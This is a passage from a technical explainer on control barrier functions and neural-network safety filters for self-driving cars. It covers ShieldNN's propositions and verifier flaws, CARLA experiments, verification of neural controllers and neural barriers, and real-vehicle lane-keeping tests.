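γ = −(∂L/∂ξ)/(∂L/∂β)

and its second derivative as

l″ = ∂γ/∂ξ + γ ∂γ/∂β

The second term appears because β changes along the curve. According to Proposition 4, l is concave if this expression is negative for every ξ from ξ₀ to π and every β from −β_max to β_max. On the curve in the worked example, the expression is about −0.38 at ξ₀ and −0.48 at π, with angles in radians.

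### Two reversed signs

Nobody can apply Proposition 3 as printed in the 2020 version. It requires ∂L/∂β to be negative over the whole rectangle and also positive along the rectangle's right-hand edge, and no function can satisfy both conditions. Calculating the signs for the worked example shows which ones are wrong:

| Quantity | Sign in Proposition 3 | Sign in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
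| ∂L/∂ξ where the curve starts | Positive | Negative |
| ∂L/∂β over the rectangle | Negative | Positive |
| ∂L/∂β along the edge ξ = π | Positive | Positive |

The printed sign of ∂L/∂ξ also contradicts Proposition 2, under which L is positive just before ξ₀ and negative after it. A correct version reverses the signs of ∂L/∂ξ at the start and of ∂L/∂β over the rectangle. The differential equation must then run in the opposite direction, so that its solution moves towards ξ = π. The printed proof also has β increasing along the solution, but the argument depends on ξ increasing. At σ = 0.6, β does not always increase, because the limit peaks at about 167° and then falls.

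With the correct signs, a shorter proof is possible without a differential equation. At any fixed ξ beyond ξ₀, L is negative at full right lock, positive at full left lock and increasing in between, so it is zero at exactly one angle. Proposition 3 has no condition for the range between −ξ₀ and ξ₀, but the formula covers it. L divided by cos β is linear in tan β, and in this range it is positive at both locks, so it is positive between them too.

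Some conditions also contain misprinted variables. In Proposition 2, for example, the check to the left of the split refers to every ξ but evaluates L only at the split, so a program that followed it literally would test a single state.

### CertifyMin

Each condition requires some function f, either L or one of its derivatives, to keep the same sign over an interval or a rectangle. The verifier checks this with an algorithm called CertifyMin, which combines a grid with the mean value theorem. The theorem implies that f can change between two points by at most the distance between them times the largest gradient on the line joining them.

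To show that f is positive, CertifyMin evaluates it on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 radians. If f is negative at any grid point, the algorithm returns "false". If f is positive but smaller than

√2 × spacing × size of the gradient

then f might reach zero inside the neighbouring cell, so the algorithm divides the spacing by ten and starts again. The factor √2 is there because the far corner of a square cell is one diagonal away. Once every point passes, the algorithm returns "true". The rectangle in the worked example has about 210 grid points at a spacing of 0.1 and about 19,000 at 0.01.

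The printed algorithm uses the gradient at the grid point, but the theorem needs the largest gradient anywhere in the cell, so a "true" from the algorithm as printed is not a proof. For example, the function f(x) = cos(20πx) − 0.5 on the interval from 0 to 1 equals 0.5 and has zero gradient at every multiple of 0.1. The printed algorithm therefore accepts it on the first pass, even though f is −1.5 halfway between those points. L is much smoother than this function, and the calculations above agree with the published conclusion for the worked example.

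A correct version needs an upper bound on the gradient over the whole cell. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, can provide one. A cruder bound follows because no sine or cosine exceeds 1.

For the worked example, the crude bound is enough to prove that the barrier is valid. The proof must show that full left lock is safe for every ξ from 0 to π. Written as P cos β + Q sin β, L changes by at most 2.14 per radian of ξ. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, its smallest value is about 0.029, at the head-on state, and it can fall by no more than 0.021 between neighbouring points. About 315 evaluations are therefore enough to prove that L stays positive over the whole range, provided the program also bounds its rounding errors.

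CertifyMin also needs a limit on the number of refinements, because it may refine the grid forever if the smallest value of f is exactly zero.

### A rejected barrier may still be valid

The conditions in the propositions are sufficient but not necessary, so a "false" often means only that this proof has failed. For example, for the same car and the same σ with a disc of 21 m radius, the general theorem of Ferlez and colleagues proves that the barrier is valid, and the steering limits calculated every 15° from 45° to 180° fit a concave curve.

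The verifier would nevertheless reject this barrier, because Proposition 4 tests the formula for l″ at every point of the rectangle, including points far from the curve. At ξ = 45°, for example, the limit is 25° to the right, but the formula is also tested at full left lock, where it gives about +1.4. A better test would cover only a narrow band around the curve. Another option is to differentiate the arctangent formula for the limit, which leaves ξ as the only variable.

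A failure proves the barrier invalid if no steering angle is safe. This happens with σ = 0.4 and the 4 m disc, because L is negative for a head-on car even at full lock.

*SC3BF* (2026) proves that valid parameters always exist for a newer obstacle barrier, though an engineer still has to find them for a particular car. The result holds for every positive safety radius, speed bound, rear-axle distance and pair of limits on acceleration and slip angle, and it also covers moving obstacles. By contrast, ShieldNN's general theorem holds only if the disc is large enough.

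### From tangents to a filter

The synthesizer builds a small ReLU network, N₀(ξ), that never falls below the true lower limit. Three tangents to the worked curve, touching it at 75°, 120° and 165°, show how this works. In degrees, with the constants rounded upwards to stay on the safe side, they are

t₁ = 0.729 ξ − 72.5

t₂ = 0.457 ξ − 46.1

t₃ = 0.152 ξ − 2.3

and the network computes

N₀(ξ) = max{−26.6, min{t₁, t₂, t₃}}

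The minimum selects the lowest tangent at each ξ, and the maximum replaces any value beyond full right lock with full right lock. A ReLU network can compute both exactly.

The upper limit is the mirror image of the lower one, so the filter clips the commanded slip angle β between the two:

β_safe = min{max{N₀(ξ), β}, −N₀(−ξ)}

(The 2020 version prints β as the input of N₀, but the limits depend on ξ.)

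When the obstacle is 60° to the right of straight ahead (ξ = 120°), the lower limit is 8.7° to the left. The filter raises a command of 2° left to 8.7° and passes a command of 12° left unchanged. At ξ = 135°, it raises a command of 15.2° left to 15.6°, even though 15.2° is already safe, because the tangent there is 0.7° above the true limit. More tangents would make such needless corrections smaller.

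The filter needs no optimiser. Its output lies between the two limits whatever command it receives, so the proof requires no knowledge of the driving network.

### Three driving agents in CARLA

In 2020, Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car had to follow a curved road at a target speed of 35 to 40 km/h, with stationary pedestrians at random positions. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. An episode ended with a penalty if the car hit a pedestrian or the side of the road, drove too fast or hardly moved. The simulator supplied the exact distance and direction of the nearest pedestrian, so the tests did not include detection errors.

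The researchers trained one agent on an empty road and two among pedestrians, one without the filter and one with it. They then tested each agent for 200 episodes with the filter off and 200 with it on. In a further test, they randomly shifted the pedestrians from their training positions.

| Training | Hit rate, filter off → on | Track completed, filter off → on | Hit rate with shifted pedestrians, off → on |
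|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 99.5% → 0.5% | 7.6% → 98.8% | 79.5% → 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% → 0% | 94.8% → 100% | 34% → 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44% → 0% | 62.4% → 100% | 60% → 0% |

With the filter, even the agent trained without pedestrians almost never collided. Over 200 episodes, a rate of 0.5% is one collision, and zero collisions are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

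The proof guarantees that, under the kinematic model, the car's centre never comes within 4 m of a pedestrian. A collision is possible only at 2.3 m or less, so the filter should have prevented every hit. It raised the average closest distance above 4 m, but the guarantee applies to every distance, not just the average. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the remaining hits to differences between the kinematic model and the simulated car. By calculation, the steering limit for a car heading straight at a pedestrian at 40 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of about 2.6 g, more than ordinary tyres can provide.

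The filter also helped during training. The agent trained with it collected 28% more reward than the one trained among pedestrians without it, and about as much as the one trained on the empty road. It hit only three pedestrians, probably in 6,000 episodes, which is one collision per 2,000 episodes. The paper's collision results refer to 60,000 episodes, but its description of the experiment and two later passages say 6,000 per agent.

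The agent trained with the filter came to depend on it. With the filter off, it hit pedestrians in 44% of episodes, compared with 8.5% for the agent trained among the same pedestrians without a filter. This is probably because the filter had prevented almost every collision during training, so the agent was seldom penalised for steering towards a pedestrian. The researchers trained only one agent in each condition, so chance may account for part of the difference. Even so, an agent trained this way should not drive without its filter, and good performance with the filter on does not show that the agent itself has learned to avoid obstacles.

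In a last experiment, the two agents that had learned among pedestrians trained for 500 more episodes on a city street. With the filter on, they then completed an average of 98% and 97% of the new track without hitting anyone. The agent that had learned on the empty road could not complete this track even after the extra training.

### Why avoiding an obstacle can take the car out of its lane

Both agents that trained among pedestrians started with a curb-hitting rate of 100%. The rate fell to 8% without the filter, but only to 30% with it. The penalty for hitting the curb was the same as for hitting a pedestrian, so both agents had a reason to avoid it. But the filter acts after the agent has chosen its steering, and it can override a command that would have kept the car on the road.

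*EnergyShield*, which uses the same barrier, reports a similar effect. Its main driving agent finished the track in 65.7% of runs without the filter and in every run with it, but its deviation from the centre of the track grew from 0.92 m to 2.87 m. For comparison, the 1.8 m wide car in the lane examples has 0.85 m to spare on each side.

The geometry of the barrier explains much of this. For a car that drives straight past a pedestrian, the barrier in the worked example requires about 4.8 m between the pedestrian and the path of the car's centre. If the car is in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, the pedestrian must be at least 3 m beyond the lane line. If the car moves over as far as the lane allows, it can pass a pedestrian who is 2.2 m beyond the line. If the pedestrian is any closer, no straight path along the lane both satisfies the barrier and keeps the car in its lane.

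The synthesized filter is even stricter if it acts at every distance, because it would steer the car away from any obstacle within 77° of straight ahead, however far away. On a road, an engineer would have to either use the full barrier condition, which includes distance, or ignore obstacles beyond a chosen range.

The two sets of steering limits can also conflict when the car is in both safe sets. Suppose the ShieldNN car is moving at parking speed and pointing 20° to the left, exactly on the edge of the turning-circle set for the lane. To stay in that set, it must steer right at full lock. A pedestrian stands 34 cm beyond the right lane line, 5.26 m from the car's centre and 60° to the right of its heading. The car is then also on the edge of the obstacle's safe set, so it must steer at least 8.7° to the left to stay in that set. No steering angle satisfies both conditions. The car could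 still brake, but ShieldNN controls only the steering.

*Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same problem for two nearby obstacles.

### Combining lane and obstacle limits

The problem is easier when the two requirements act on different controls. Xu and colleagues, whose lane-keeping barrier covers a range of speeds, combine it with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Lane-keeping adjusts the steering, and cruise control adjusts the force at the wheels. The two still affect each other, because the sideways motion depends on the car's speed and turning affects the forward motion. They handle this with a contract, in which each controller guarantees that it will stay within certain limits and assumes that the other will too. The resulting proof covers both controllers running together, but it does not solve the conflict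 above, in which the lane and the obstacle both restrict the steering.

When several barriers act on the same control, an engineer has to show that some control always satisfies all of them. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that early methods merged the barriers into one function but did not address this question. That paper constructs the barriers so that they are compatible from the start. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* proves that, for barriers with flat boundaries whose directions meet a certain condition, one full-strength control satisfies every barrier that can be active. The control there is a vector with limited length, so the result does not carry over directly to steering a car.

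In *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions with Application to Lane Keeping*, Cavorsi, Khajenejad and colleagues (2020) avoid the conflict by replacing "and" with "or". When an obstacle blocks the road, they split the lane into two virtual lanes, one curving around each side of the obstacle. The car has to satisfy the lane-keeping barrier for at least one of these lanes.

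This works because if the car can stay in each of two sets forever, it can also stay in their union by remaining in whichever set it is already in, but it may not be able to stay in their intersection. The method has no barrier for the obstacle itself, so safety depends on drawing the two virtual lanes far enough away from it.

Their lane barrier is the parabola of Ames and colleagues, adapted to a controller that acts in steps. It requires extra room equal to half the distance the car drifts sideways in one step, which is 2 mm at a lateral speed of 0.4 m/s with 10-millisecond steps. Choosing between lanes makes the optimisation harder, because it has to determine which barrier to enforce as well as how much to steer.

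In a simulation at 8.3 m/s, the car began 0.8 m to one side of the lane's centre and took the right-hand path. It stayed within 0.9 m of the centre of that path and kept its sideways acceleration within 0.3 g. The barrier for the other path became negative, as the "or" allows. In several runs, the car seemed to take whichever side it was already accelerating towards. Cavorsi and colleagues did not test the method on a real car.

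An obstacle can also be treated as part of the road's edge. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, describe each edge as a chain of short line segments, which can follow any shape. They cover the car with three circles and require each circle to stay clear of both edges, which gives six barrier conditions. The filter can change both the acceleration and the steering rate.

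The ShieldNN paper tested the filter on a deliberately undertrained driving network in four simulated road layouts, with five 30-second runs in each. Without the filter, the network hit the road's edge between 7 and 29 times per run on average, depending on the layout. With the filter, it did not hit the edge in any run. Each calculation took less than 25 milliseconds.

There is no guarantee that a safe control always exists for the filter to choose. A sudden narrowing or a detour around an obstacle can leave it without one, especially when the control limits are tight. The limits in the simulation were very loose: the steering angle could change at up to 40 radians per second, fast enough to go from straight ahead to 45° in about 20 milliseconds. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a car with slower steering. The filter also ignores other vehicles.

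### Using the barrier to decide how long a car can wait

*EnergyShield* aims to save the power that a large driving network uses on board by having an outside computer process the sensor data. The car holds its last command until the reply arrives. The longer it waits, the closer its state may get to the edge of the safe set.

The value of h sets the deadline. The longest safe wait ν is the solution of

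√2 · L_h · s · ν · e^(L_f ν) = h

where s measures how fast the state is changing under the held command. The constant L_h bounds how fast h can change with the state, and L_f bounds how fast the motion itself can change. The left-hand side is the most that h could change during the wait, so h cannot reach zero before the deadline. If the reply is late, the car runs the network on board and the filter corrects its command. The system also estimates how long a reply will take and skips requests that would probably miss the deadline. A wrong estimate can waste energy but does not affect safety.

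On-board computing used 113.5 millijoules per evaluation. With the filter active, *EnergyShield* cut this by 24.3% in one mode and 54.6% in another. Within 4 m of an obstacle, it saved almost no energy because the car could not safely wait.

A controller that acts in steps also needs the extra distance margin ρ, which can be large. In the worked ShieldNN example, at 20 m/s with 20-millisecond steps, the proof's method gives a ρ of about 3.1 m if it uses the true steepest slope of the stand-off curve. (The printed bound on that slope is much larger than the true value at σ = 0.48.) With this margin, the filter applies full steering lock when a car heading straight for the obstacle is 10.8 m from the obstacle's centre, instead of 7.7 m.

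The proof that this margin works relies on ShieldNN's verifier having established concavity, so it too needs a corrected CertifyMin. It also includes a false statement, that holding full lock away from the obstacle keeps the car safe for any length of time. By calculation, if the worked car starts 4 m from the obstacle's centre, faces directly away from it and holds full left lock, its centre follows a circle that passes through the obstacle. For the proof, the statement has to hold only for a step or two, because the filter recalculates the steering at every step. The obstacle's limits allow full left lock until the car has turned far enough for ξ to reach −64°, which takes much longer than two steps.

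## Proving that a neural network stays within the limits

A filter makes the steering safe whatever network is driving, but it does not improve the network, and a network that trains with a filter can learn to depend on it. An engineer can instead try to prove, before the car drives, that one network always chooses a safe steering angle. Such a network needs no filter, so it avoids the problem of a filter overriding its steering and pushing the car towards the edge of the road.

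The property to prove is

for every state x in C, the steering N(x) lies in the safe steering set at x

where N is the network and C is the safe set behind the steering limits. If this holds, the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in C, and the modelled car stays in C for ever. (A ReLU network also meets the theorem's Lipschitz condition, because it is continuous and has finitely many flat pieces.) If an engineer proves the property only for headings below 5°, the guarantee ends when the car first reaches 5°.

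ShieldNN's verifier does not do this, because it examines the limits and not the driving network.

### Checking a network cell by cell

Since C contains infinitely many states, a verifier divides it into cells. For each cell, it calculates a range that contains every output the network can produce there and compares this range with the steering limits in that cell.

In this example, the point car travels at 8 m/s with 0.85 m of room on each side. Its sideways acceleration limit is 0.3 g, which corresponds to a steering angle of 7.3°. The steering limit comes from the turning-circle barrier with α₀ = 1 per second. For a car on the left that points left, this limit becomes stricter as y or ψ grows, so within a cell it is always strictest at the corner where both are largest.

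Suppose a very small network steers the car, and the car cuts off any command beyond 7.3°. Two ReLU units act when the car is on the left:

a₁ = ReLU(y + 6ψ − 0.3)

a₂ = ReLU(y − 0.45)

tan δ = −0.1 a₁ − 0.2 a₂

Two more units, the mirror images of these, act on the right and are zero in the cells below.

In the cell where y is between 0.40 and 0.50 m and ψ is between 0.04 and 0.05 radians, the input to a₁ is between 0.34 and 0.50, so this unit is on. The input to a₂ is between −0.05 and 0.05, so that unit may be on or off, and its output is between 0 and 0.05. Therefore tan δ is between −0.060 and −0.034, which means the network steers between 1.9° and 3.4° to the right. The strictest limit in the cell requires at least 1.4° to the right, so the network is safe at every state there.

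The same calculation for three cells gives three different verdicts:

| Lateral position | Heading to the left | Network's steering to the right | Steering to the right that the limit requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.50 m | 2.3–2.9° | 1.9–3.4° | At most 1.4° | Proved safe |
| 0.50–0.60 m | 2.9–3.4° | 3.4–5.5° | 1.4–4.1° | Undecided |
| 0.44–0.45 m | 6.9–7.2° | 4.9–5.1° | 5.4–5.7° | Proved unsafe |

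The second cell is undecided because the verifier compares the network's gentlest steering with the strictest limit, but these occur at opposite corners of the cell, so no state has both. If the verifier halves the cell in both directions, all four quarters pass.

Bounds that vary with the state need fewer splits. If the input z to a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the unit's output is never negative and never above the straight line

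u(z − l)/(u − l)

For a₂ in the first cell, this line is 0.5z + 0.025. A verifier can carry such lines through the network layer by layer to get two linear functions of the state, one below the network's output and one above it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique, called linear bound propagation.

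The verifier repeatedly splits the undecided cells to map where the network fails. At 0.4 m left of the centre line, this network steers too gently at headings between about 5.2° and 10.8°. It is safe at smaller headings, and from 10.8° up to the edge of the safe set at 11.7°. Test drives that started at 4° and 11° would both have begun in safe states. An engineer can use the map to choose new training examples, or to run a filter only where the network fails.

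A network that breaks the barrier condition may still keep the car in its lane. A step-by-step calculation shows that a car starting from the worst corner of the third cell becomes parallel to the lane about 0.67 m from the centre line, with 18 cm to spare. A larger α₀ would remove some of these failures from the map.

The method is sound, meaning it never accepts a false property, as long as the program rounds its bounds outwards. It is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true one. If the network's output exactly equals the limit at some state, the cell around that state stays undecided however small it becomes. The number of cells is also a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

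### From a safe rule to a safe network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) arrives at the same kind of property from a different starting point. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X is a program for building and checking proofs in it.

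VerSAILLE starts from a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state but does not choose between them. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof includes an invariant, which is a set of states that such a controller never leaves. The tool ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its allowed actions. A verifier searches the invariant for a state where the network's action violates the formula. If no such state exists, the safety proof also applies to the network.

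The invariant corresponds to C, and the formula to the safe steering set. VerSAILLE is sound and its guarantee has no time limit, but it needs an envelope already proved safe.

The last step is difficult because most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, while braking distances and turning circles involve squares. Mosaic, the second part of the method, encloses the curved constraints between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. Some of the counterexamples are false alarms caused by this approximation. Mosaic identifies these by using the linear formula that describes a ReLU network on each of its pieces. It substitutes that formula into the original curved constraint and solves the small remaining problem exactly. This makes Mosaic sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks and polynomial constraints.

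The largest test involved eight networks that advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 ReLU units, and the previous advice determines which network is in use. Teuber and colleagues proved that two of them are safe, the ones used after the advice "do not climb" or "do not descend". The proofs took about 17 and 21 minutes. For the "do not climb" network, linear approximation alone would have left false alarms, so the proof also needed the exact step.

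The other six networks were unsafe. Mosaic listed between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions for each, in 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one case, the pilot was already climbing on the system's advice when the network advised a strong descent, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. All these results assume that the other aircraft flies level. A partial search of cases where it climbs or descends found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well.

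### Two networks on a simulated motorway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* applies the method to a car's acceleration but not to its steering. The car drives on a straight, single-lane road, and the network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating.

The main rule for a car that follows another is

x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2b₂)

where x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the following car, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. The braking rate b₁ is the least that the following car can count on, and b₂ is the hardest that the car ahead can manage. Each position is that of a single point on the car, so the two cars do not collide as long as these points stay at least L apart. The rule therefore requires enough room to stop without a collision even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the following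 car does anything other than brake, the rule adds the distance it might cover before its controller next runs. Braking is always allowed, so the network can break the rule only by failing to brake.

Neither of the two networks that the researchers trained turned out to be safe:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
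| Simulated crashes from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes from these regions, car ahead braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Braking would have prevented all 538 of the first network's crashes in ordinary traffic. The researchers attribute the failures largely to the simulator, where the cars ahead seldom braked hard, so training did little to prepare the network for hard braking. In 1,000 test drives behind a car that did brake hard, the network crashed 996 times. With either a monitor that replaced unsafe actions or a shield that chose the safe action to which the network gave the highest probability, there were no crashes.

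The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 units, and its training was changed so that a car might begin an emergency stop at any control step, with a probability of 15%. This network drove 1,000 test runs behind hard-braking cars without crashing. The verifier then found 11,059 regions in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations that started from these regions produced thousands of crashes, which the test runs had missed because they started elsewhere.

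The table does not show which network is safer, because counterexample regions differ in size and the check of the second network covered up to five cars instead of two. A few hundred of the second network's starting points also led to a crash when the car made an emergency stop, even though the proof rules out such crashes. They happened because the simulator moved the cars forward in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps they disappeared, but almost all of the crashes under the network's control remained.

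The same method could in principle cover lane-keeping, with the turning-circle set as the invariant and its steering limit as the formula. An engineer would first have to prove the envelope in KeYmaera X. Mosaic would also need polynomial bounds on sin ψ, which appears in the lane equations and is not a polynomial. Neither paper attempts this. Teuber and colleagues' nearest case is an airship that a network steers through wind gusts. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier showed it was unsafe in large parts of the state space.

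### Following sets of states through time

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible initial states and calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in a moment later. It then repeats the calculation from each new set. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the car is safe for the period covered. The method doesn't need a barrier or an envelope.

Each set has to be slightly too large, and the excess can build up. In one example, cars use the two-term steering formula of Chen and colleagues at 8 m/s, and their starting positions differ by up to 10 cm and their starting headings by up to 0.01 radians. All the cars settle towards the centre line, and after 10 seconds their positions differ by only about 2 cm. But a simple program that draws a new rectangle around the states every tenth of a second ends up with one about 85 cm wide, because each rectangle includes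 combinations of position and heading that no car has reached, and the program carries them into the next step.

Reachability tools use shapes that fit more tightly than rectangles, but the computed sets still include some states the car cannot reach. The method is therefore sound but usually not complete, since a set may touch the lane line when no real trajectory does. Teuber and colleagues note that such guarantees often cover only seconds of driving, and argue that a guarantee for cruise control should not depend on trip length. Reachability analysis can give a guarantee with no time limit if a later set fits inside the starting set, because the same argument then repeats indefinitely, but the unreachable states that accumulate in the sets often prevent this.

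These calculations take a lot of computation, so an engineer might train a second network to predict their results. Its predictions are not proofs, even if they agree with a sound verifier in all 100 test cases. If those cases are a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and it could be higher for other kinds of cases. The verifier's positive results are proofs, but only for the cases it checked. An engineer can use the predictions to decide which other cases to verify first, but the verifier still has to check each one.

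### When the barrier is itself a network

In the lane and obstacle examples, h is a formula written by hand. For a system with many state variables or complicated forces, researchers may not know a good formula, so they often train a neural network to serve as h. This network takes the state and returns a number, but does not steer. C is the set of states where that number is zero or positive. A verifier has to show that C contains no forbidden state and that, at every point on the edge of C, some available control keeps the system inside.

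ReLU networks cause a particular problem here because their flat pieces meet at creases, where h has no single slope. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show with a small example why the creases matter. The system is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

and the barrier is h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLU units computes exactly. The safe set is a diamond. On each of its four sides, some value of u keeps the state inside. At the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the side on the right requires u ≤ −5 and the side on the left requires u ≥ 5. No control does both, and x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the control is, so the state leaves the diamond. A verifier that checked only the flat sides would accept this barrier.

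Zhang and colleagues therefore check every flat piece that the edge of C passes through and every place on the edge where these pieces meet. They first divide the state space into small cubes and use bounds on the network to discard those that the edge cannot cross. For each remaining piece and intersection, an optimiser looks for a state where no control works. One of their test systems is close to ShieldNN's problem. An aircraft flying at constant speed has to avoid a tree trunk and can control only its rate of turn. The barrier network for this system had two layers of 64 units and 6,545 pieces on its edge, and the check took 3.3 hours. For a spacecraft with six state variables and a barrier network with three layers of 32 units, the check covered 207,405 pieces and took 3.9 hours.

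Most of that time went into finding the pieces. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, reduce it in two ways. During training, they penalise a network whose units switch on and off too often along the edge, which leaves fewer pieces to check. In one spacecraft example, using a network with four layers of eight units, this cut the pieces from more than 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the safe set. Their verifier also starts from one piece on the edge and moves from neighbour to neighbour instead of searching the whole state space, and it tries quick tests before the slower exact one.

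| System | Network | 2023 method | *SEEV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial test system, 2 state variables | 2 layers of 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Aircraft and tree, 3 state variables | 1 layer of 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft, 6 state variables | 4 layers of 8 | 299 s | 60 s |
| Test system with 8 state variables | 4 layers of 16 | Over 3 hours | 22.4 s |

In principle both methods are sound and complete, and their proofs, like all barrier proofs, hold for all time. In practice the result depends on the solver. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, point out that the 2023 method needs the true minimum of a nonlinear problem, which its optimiser often fails to find. If the optimiser stops at a higher value, it can miss a violation. They add that a failed check with this method does not show that the barrier is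 wrong. *SEEV* uses dReal, a solver that allows for a small numerical error, for its final problems. A barrier that passes is valid, but dReal may reject one that only just meets the condition.

Ren and colleagues also remove the need to check intersections, for systems whose controller is already fixed. Let w be the slope of h on one flat piece and f(x) the rate of change of the state. The set C is forward-invariant if and only if

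w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every point of the edge that lies in the piece, for every piece that the edge properly crosses or runs along. The corners then take care of themselves. With a fixed controller, f is continuous, so at the top of the diamond the same f would have to satisfy the conditions of both sides, and the test on one of the two sides would fail. If ten pieces meet at a point, the older method may have to examine up to 1,023 combinations of them, while the new one examines fewer than ten pieces.

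Ren and colleagues tested their method on 24 barriers for systems with two to six state variables, and proved 17 valid and seven invalid. Where both methods finished, theirs was faster than the 2023 one in all but one case, by a factor of up to 30. It is sound and complete if the system's equations are polynomial and the solver is exact. For other equations they use dReal, which can leave a case undecided. Larger networks still take much longer to check. For a system with six state variables, the check took about 90 times as long with two layers of 12 units as with two layers of eight.

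Vertovec and colleagues give up exactness in exchange for size. They return to cells, with straight-line bounds on the network, on its slopes and on the equations of motion. The barrier condition multiplies slopes by rates of change, so they also need bounds on products. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, which gives

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀

The right-hand side contains no product of two unknowns. If the program can't use the bounds to prove or disprove the condition in a cell, it cuts the cell across its longest edge and tries again.

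The method also works for smooth networks, which have no flat pieces to list. It verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds on an old graphics card, while dReal ran out of time. Its hardest case needed about three million cells and 36 minutes. The method is sound and can also prove a barrier invalid, but it is not guaranteed to reach a conclusion. Cells where h or the barrier condition is close to zero need the most splitting.

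Verifying a barrier does not prove that the driving network is safe. It proves that a safe control exists at every point on the edge of the safe set, but the network may output a different one. In the aircraft example, Zhang and colleagues found a state just inside the edge where the controller was unsafe even though the barrier was valid. Without any turn, h would have risen slowly, but the controller turned the aircraft so that h fell at a rate of 1.3 per unit of time. An engineer can use the barrier to filter the controller, or compare the controller with the barrier's limits cell by cell and retrain it where it fails.

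## What a certificate covers on a real road

A certificate for a driving controller depends on assumptions. For the lane ellipse, it guarantees that a car that starts inside the ellipse stays inside it if five main assumptions hold: the car moves as the kinematic bicycle model predicts, the controller knows the car's lateral position and heading exactly, the wheels reach a new steering angle instantly, the controller corrects that angle continuously, and the lane is straight. A proof that a neural network respects the steering limits depends on the same assumptions, because the limits come from the same model. No real car satisfies all five exactly, so an engineer has to find out how far the car can depart from each one before it is at risk.

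### A driver who tried to leave the lane

Vörös and colleagues tested the ellipse in 2025 with a drive-by-wire prototype on a closed track. The car drove at a constant 6, 8 or 10 m/s. Once the car had reached its set speed, the computer placed a virtual lane around it, with the car parallel to the lane and 0.1 m from the centre line. A human driver then tried to steer out of the lane. He could not see it and could judge roughly where its edges were only from the filter's reactions. Satellite positioning and motion sensors measured the car's state 200 times a second, and the filter ran at the same rate.

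As the car neared the edge, the filter took over, steered it until it was almost parallel to the lane, and then gave control back to the driver. The sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s². In places the measured state slipped slightly outside the ellipse, which the certificate rules out, but the car never left the lane.

The researchers noticed a delay between a change in the steering angle and the car's rotation, which they attributed to flexibility in the steering and the behaviour of the tyres. The filter calculates each limit as if there were no delay, so the car turned a little later than planned. The car stayed in the lane because the margin between the ellipse and the lane lines is widest when the car is parallel to the lane, and the filter was steering it towards that heading.

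The same small error would be more serious if the car pointed about 12° towards the line, where the margin is smallest. The tests probably did not come close to the hardest cases. By the model's formula, 2 m/s² at 10 m/s corresponds to a steering angle of 3.2°, about a third of the largest angle that any state in the ellipse can require.

No neural network drove the car in these tests. The longer journal article, *Safe Lane-Keeping With Control Barrier Functions* by Vörös, Jiang and colleagues, adds the filter to an automatic lane-keeping controller. It uses simulations to study how the filter affects the car's motion, steering signals and passenger comfort. In experiments, a test vehicle again stayed inside the lane. The article still uses the kinematic model and presents its results as a basis for controllers that use more realistic models.

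### What the ellipse demands of the tyres

The kinematic model assumes that the tyres never slip sideways, and whether that is reasonable depends on how hard the filter makes the car turn. On the edge of the ellipse h is zero, so the steering threshold is −A/B. Both A and B are proportional to the speed, which therefore cancels:

tan δ = −l sin ψ (bψ + 2cy)/(by − 2ψ)

For the test car, the largest correction this can require is 9.9°. It occurs when the car is about 0.17 m left of the centre line and points 11.5° to the left. The filter asks for the same angle at walking pace and on a motorway, but the sideways acceleration, V² tan δ/l, grows with the square of the speed:

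| Speed | Sideways acceleration at 9.9° |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 2.2 m/s² |
| 8 m/s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 6.2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m/s | 9.7 m/s² (about 1 g) |
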